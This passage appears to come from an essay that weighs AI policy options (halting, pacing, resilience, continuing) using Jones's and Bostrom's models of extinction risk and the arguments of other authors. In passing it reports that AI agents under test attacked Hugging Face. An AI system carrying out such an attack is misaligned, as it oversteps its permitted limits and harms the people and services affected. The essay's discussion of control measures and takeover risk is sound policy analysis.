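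Once future generations count, the medical benefits of AI hardly matter. The case for waiting a year then depends mainly on whether that year's work would reduce the risk of extinction from AI by more than the risk of extinction from other causes during the year. This doesn't always favour a long delay. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

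### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones works out how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, each year of using AI makes people 10 percent richer but carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction.

A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 on standard estimates, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people get richer because they value safety more, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. People should stop using the AI when the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the risk, which here is 10.

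How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being (log utility), people should continue for 40 years. They end up 55 times richer if they survive, but the chance of extinction is about one in three. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before (a risk aversion of 2), they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have faced a 4 percent chance of extinction.

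If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the stopping point falls to 5. The ratio is already 6, so people shouldn't use the AI at all, even with log utility. Jones says his yearly risks are "completely made up", and nobody can measure the real risk well enough to tell 1 percent from 2. The first model is therefore no help in deciding whether to stop AI today.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. Growth without AI would be 2 percent a year. These are the largest risks of extinction worth taking to raise it to 10 percent:

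| Risk aversion | Life expectancy stays at 100 years | AI doubles it to 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or more, even infinite wealth hardly changes the acceptable risks in the first column. They rise from 4.9 to 7.1 percent for a risk aversion of 2, and from 1.9 to 2.6 percent for 3, because there is a limit to how much good money can do. Longer life has no such limit in the model, so people should risk much more for it. This suggests that the case for hurrying depends on medicine, and that general prosperity adds little to it.

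With a risk aversion of 2 and infinite wealth, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't lengthen life. If AI does lengthen life, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would also live longer.

That last figure is a good reason to doubt the model's method, which is to add up the well-being of everyone who will ever live. Under this method, a high enough chance of longer lives for many future people can outweigh a 90 percent chance that there will be no future people. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He acknowledges that many people see a difference, and those people would accept less risk than his table suggests.

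The model also leaves out safety research. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by letting people pause AI development. Houlden later found an error in the code that calculated the best pauses. In the corrected version, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### Bostrom's surgical patient

Bostrom did much to make people worry about superintelligence, but he now argues that people alive today may have good reason to want it fairly soon. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die from an operation but will certainly die without one.

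He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. Superintelligence might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise that average to about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching it now and never having it, launching increases life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

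Bostrom doesn't conclude that people should accept a 97 percent risk, because they can also wait for a safer operation. In his basic model, the best waiting time depends on the risk today and on how quickly safety work reduces it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these figures, among others:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today is 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
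| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes sense only if the risk is high and falls at a moderate pace. If it falls very quickly, people don't need to wait long, and if it barely falls, waiting gains them little.

However, the basic model overstates the harm of a short delay. To get a life expectancy of 40 years, Bostrom gives everyone a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. That would mean about 205 million deaths a year, but he also cites 170,000 deaths a day, which is only 62 million a year. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so far fewer of them would lose their chance of a very long life in a one-year delay than the model implies.

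This changes the answer at levels of risk that many experts consider realistic. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting is better under his numbers only if the risk starts above 19 percent. With the actual death rate, the same formula gives a threshold of about 6 percent.

In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest just after AGI first exists, when researchers can study the real system and use its help. The best plan is then often to build AGI quickly and pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But the pause helps only if the system does no harm before its release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested when they did so. Hurrying might also use up the lead a company would need in order to pause.

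The comparison with surgery also has a moral weakness. A patient consents to his own operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on eight billion people without their consent. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy. His analysis leaves out future generations, and including them could reverse the result.

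Nick Bostrom says that his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't support any particular policy by itself. One commenter on the paper expects people to quote it as a case for acceleration anyway. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström already reads it that way in a hostile review, *Full Speed Ahead*, and calls such a position "abhorrent".

### Could safety measures make things worse?

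Both Jones and Bostrom assume that safety work helps. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that it could do harm. They imagine a rock climber, four feet off the ground and certain to fall, who asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so if she is given it, she will die instead of breaking a few bones.

They apply this to AI in four premises:

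1. A serious AI failure is certain to happen eventually.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

One objection is that safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction. Even if safety kept pace on average, one brief lapse could be disastrous. These are reasons to expect trouble, but they don't make failure certain. Safety measures with a good chance of preventing disaster altogether could be well worth the risk of a worse disaster if they eventually fail.

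The argument also depends on the early failure stopping AI development for good. Suppose that leaving out safety measures would cause an accident that killed 10,000 people, and that if development continues, the later chance of extinction is 20 percent without the measures and 10 percent with them. Leaving them out is better only if the accident has at least an even chance of stopping development permanently. The attack on Hugging Face, which was much less serious, delayed some of OpenAI's work by weeks.

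Cappelen and colleagues accept a similar point about a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. If nobody can prevent the later attacks, we should still save the village, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. They doubt that the future of AI is so fixed.

The argument has two further limits, both of which they mention. First, above a certain height every fall is fatal, so chalk can't make a fall any worse. Likewise, once AI could kill everyone, safety measures couldn't make a failure any worse, unless AI could do something worse than that. Second, some measures are more like handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she slips. Cutting off a model's internet access similarly prevents some failures and limits the damage from others.

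The argument is strongest against measures that make a system look safe enough to sell without making it much easier to control. Binder adds that developers who value only their own survival may take bigger gambles than is good for humanity, so giving them better safety techniques may not always reduce the total risk.

### An enforced halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want countries to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. According to Bostrom, their proposed treaty has no end date, though they seem to want people to build superintelligence eventually. If they are right that the first attempt would almost certainly kill everyone, the ban is reasonable. Even in Bostrom's basic model, people should never launch superintelligence if the risk is 99 percent and isn't falling.

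The strongest objection to a long halt is that it would become harder to enforce over time. As chips and algorithms improved, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller computers. Bostrom warns that an enforcement system strong enough to do this could become totalitarian. If countries exempted national security, AI development would move to their armed forces. And if the halt ended after years of progress in hardware, AI might advance much more suddenly than it would have without the halt.

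These problems are much less serious for a halt of a year or two, because the necessary hardware would still be easy to find. A short halt wouldn't satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, but someone who put the risk at 10 percent might prefer it to their treaty.

### Paced development

Under paced development, companies continue to improve AI but slow down or stop when they lack evidence that they can control it. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary versions of this. Bostrom considers it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead to take precautions, because this requires no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the current lead is only a few months.

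A law could make the pause longer, but somebody would have to decide when the evidence was good enough to end it. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails each safety test 20 percent of the time. A system with a 10 percent risk would be less than twice as likely to pass five tests in a row as one with a 20 percent risk. A company losing money would be tempted to treat five passes as proof of safety.

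A pause is also hard to time. Clear evidence of danger may come too late to act on, but if people pause too early and nothing happens, they may be less willing to pause again when it matters.

### Resilience without restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that estimates of existential risk should guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

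Their first argument is that AI will change society over decades. Companies have to turn a new method into products, and then people have to change how they work. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because owners first had to redesign their factories. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

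Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the danger comes from an AI system's power, not its intelligence, and that people can limit that power. They doubt that AI will be much more capable than people *using* AI. For example, they predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They argue that people can control AI with methods engineers already use, such as audits, automatic shut-offs and restricting a system's access to what its task requires. They expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work.

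They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could help settle it. They compare it to an asteroid that had about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth until astronomers took more measurements. They also think organisations would find badly misaligned systems early. For example, if a robot was told to fetch paperclips quickly and stole them, its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important.

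So they recommend resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. A model can't distinguish a request for a persuasive marketing email from a request for a fraudulent one, so improving email filters makes more sense than stopping the model from writing. They would guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) also lists protecting democratic institutions and building up technical expertise among their proposals.

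They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because this concentrates power and denies defenders the best tools. A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, adds that such attempts would gain only a few months, because the main techniques for building AI are widely known. To gain more time, governments would need more and more control over what people publish and release.

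The essay also points out that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding certain software flaws. These tools are freely available, and defenders have benefited from them because defenders know their own systems best. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have invested too little in resilience, partly because it requires many agencies to work together.

This is probably the best policy if the main danger is people misusing AI, and much of it would be worth doing anyway. It is less convincing as a complete response to misalignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks come mainly from deploying AI, but the attack on Hugging Face began during a test. AI companies can also use a new model in their own research without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual but denies that this makes AI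 like earlier technologies. The asteroid comparison is weak too, because measuring an asteroid doesn't bring it closer, while researchers learn about advanced AI largely by building it.

### Continuing for the benefits

Vermeer, who worked on RAND's study of extinction, thinks the benefits of AI are a reason to continue despite the uncertain risk. A policy that ignored those benefits could let millions of people die. But they are a much stronger argument against giving up AI permanently than against slowing it down, because most of them would still be available after a year's delay. Some might not require superintelligence. Bostrom notes that if less advanced AI led to effective treatments for ageing, people could wait much longer for the rest.

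The best choice among the four policies depends largely on how hard advanced AI is to control:

| Policy | If control is nearly impossible | If control is possible but takes time | If control is easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced halt | Prevents catastrophe for as long as it holds | Allows time for safety work, but may last too long | Costs lives that AI could have saved |
| Paced development | Postpones catastrophe, unless the pace falls to zero | Probably the best choice | Delays the benefits a little |
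| Resilience without restriction | Limits early accidents but probably not the final one | Helps, but may not allow enough time | Probably the best choice |
| Continuing for the benefits | Leads to catastrophe | Depends on luck | Brings the benefits soonest, but leaves people exposed to misuse |

Nobody knows which column describes the real world, so there is reason to favour policies that people can change as they learn more. Pacing is fairly easy to reverse, because a country that finds it has been too cautious can speed up again. Most resilience measures are too, and a country can adopt both. The exception is the free release of the most powerful models, which Narayanan and Kapoor think can help defenders, because nobody can take a model back once thousands of people have copied it.
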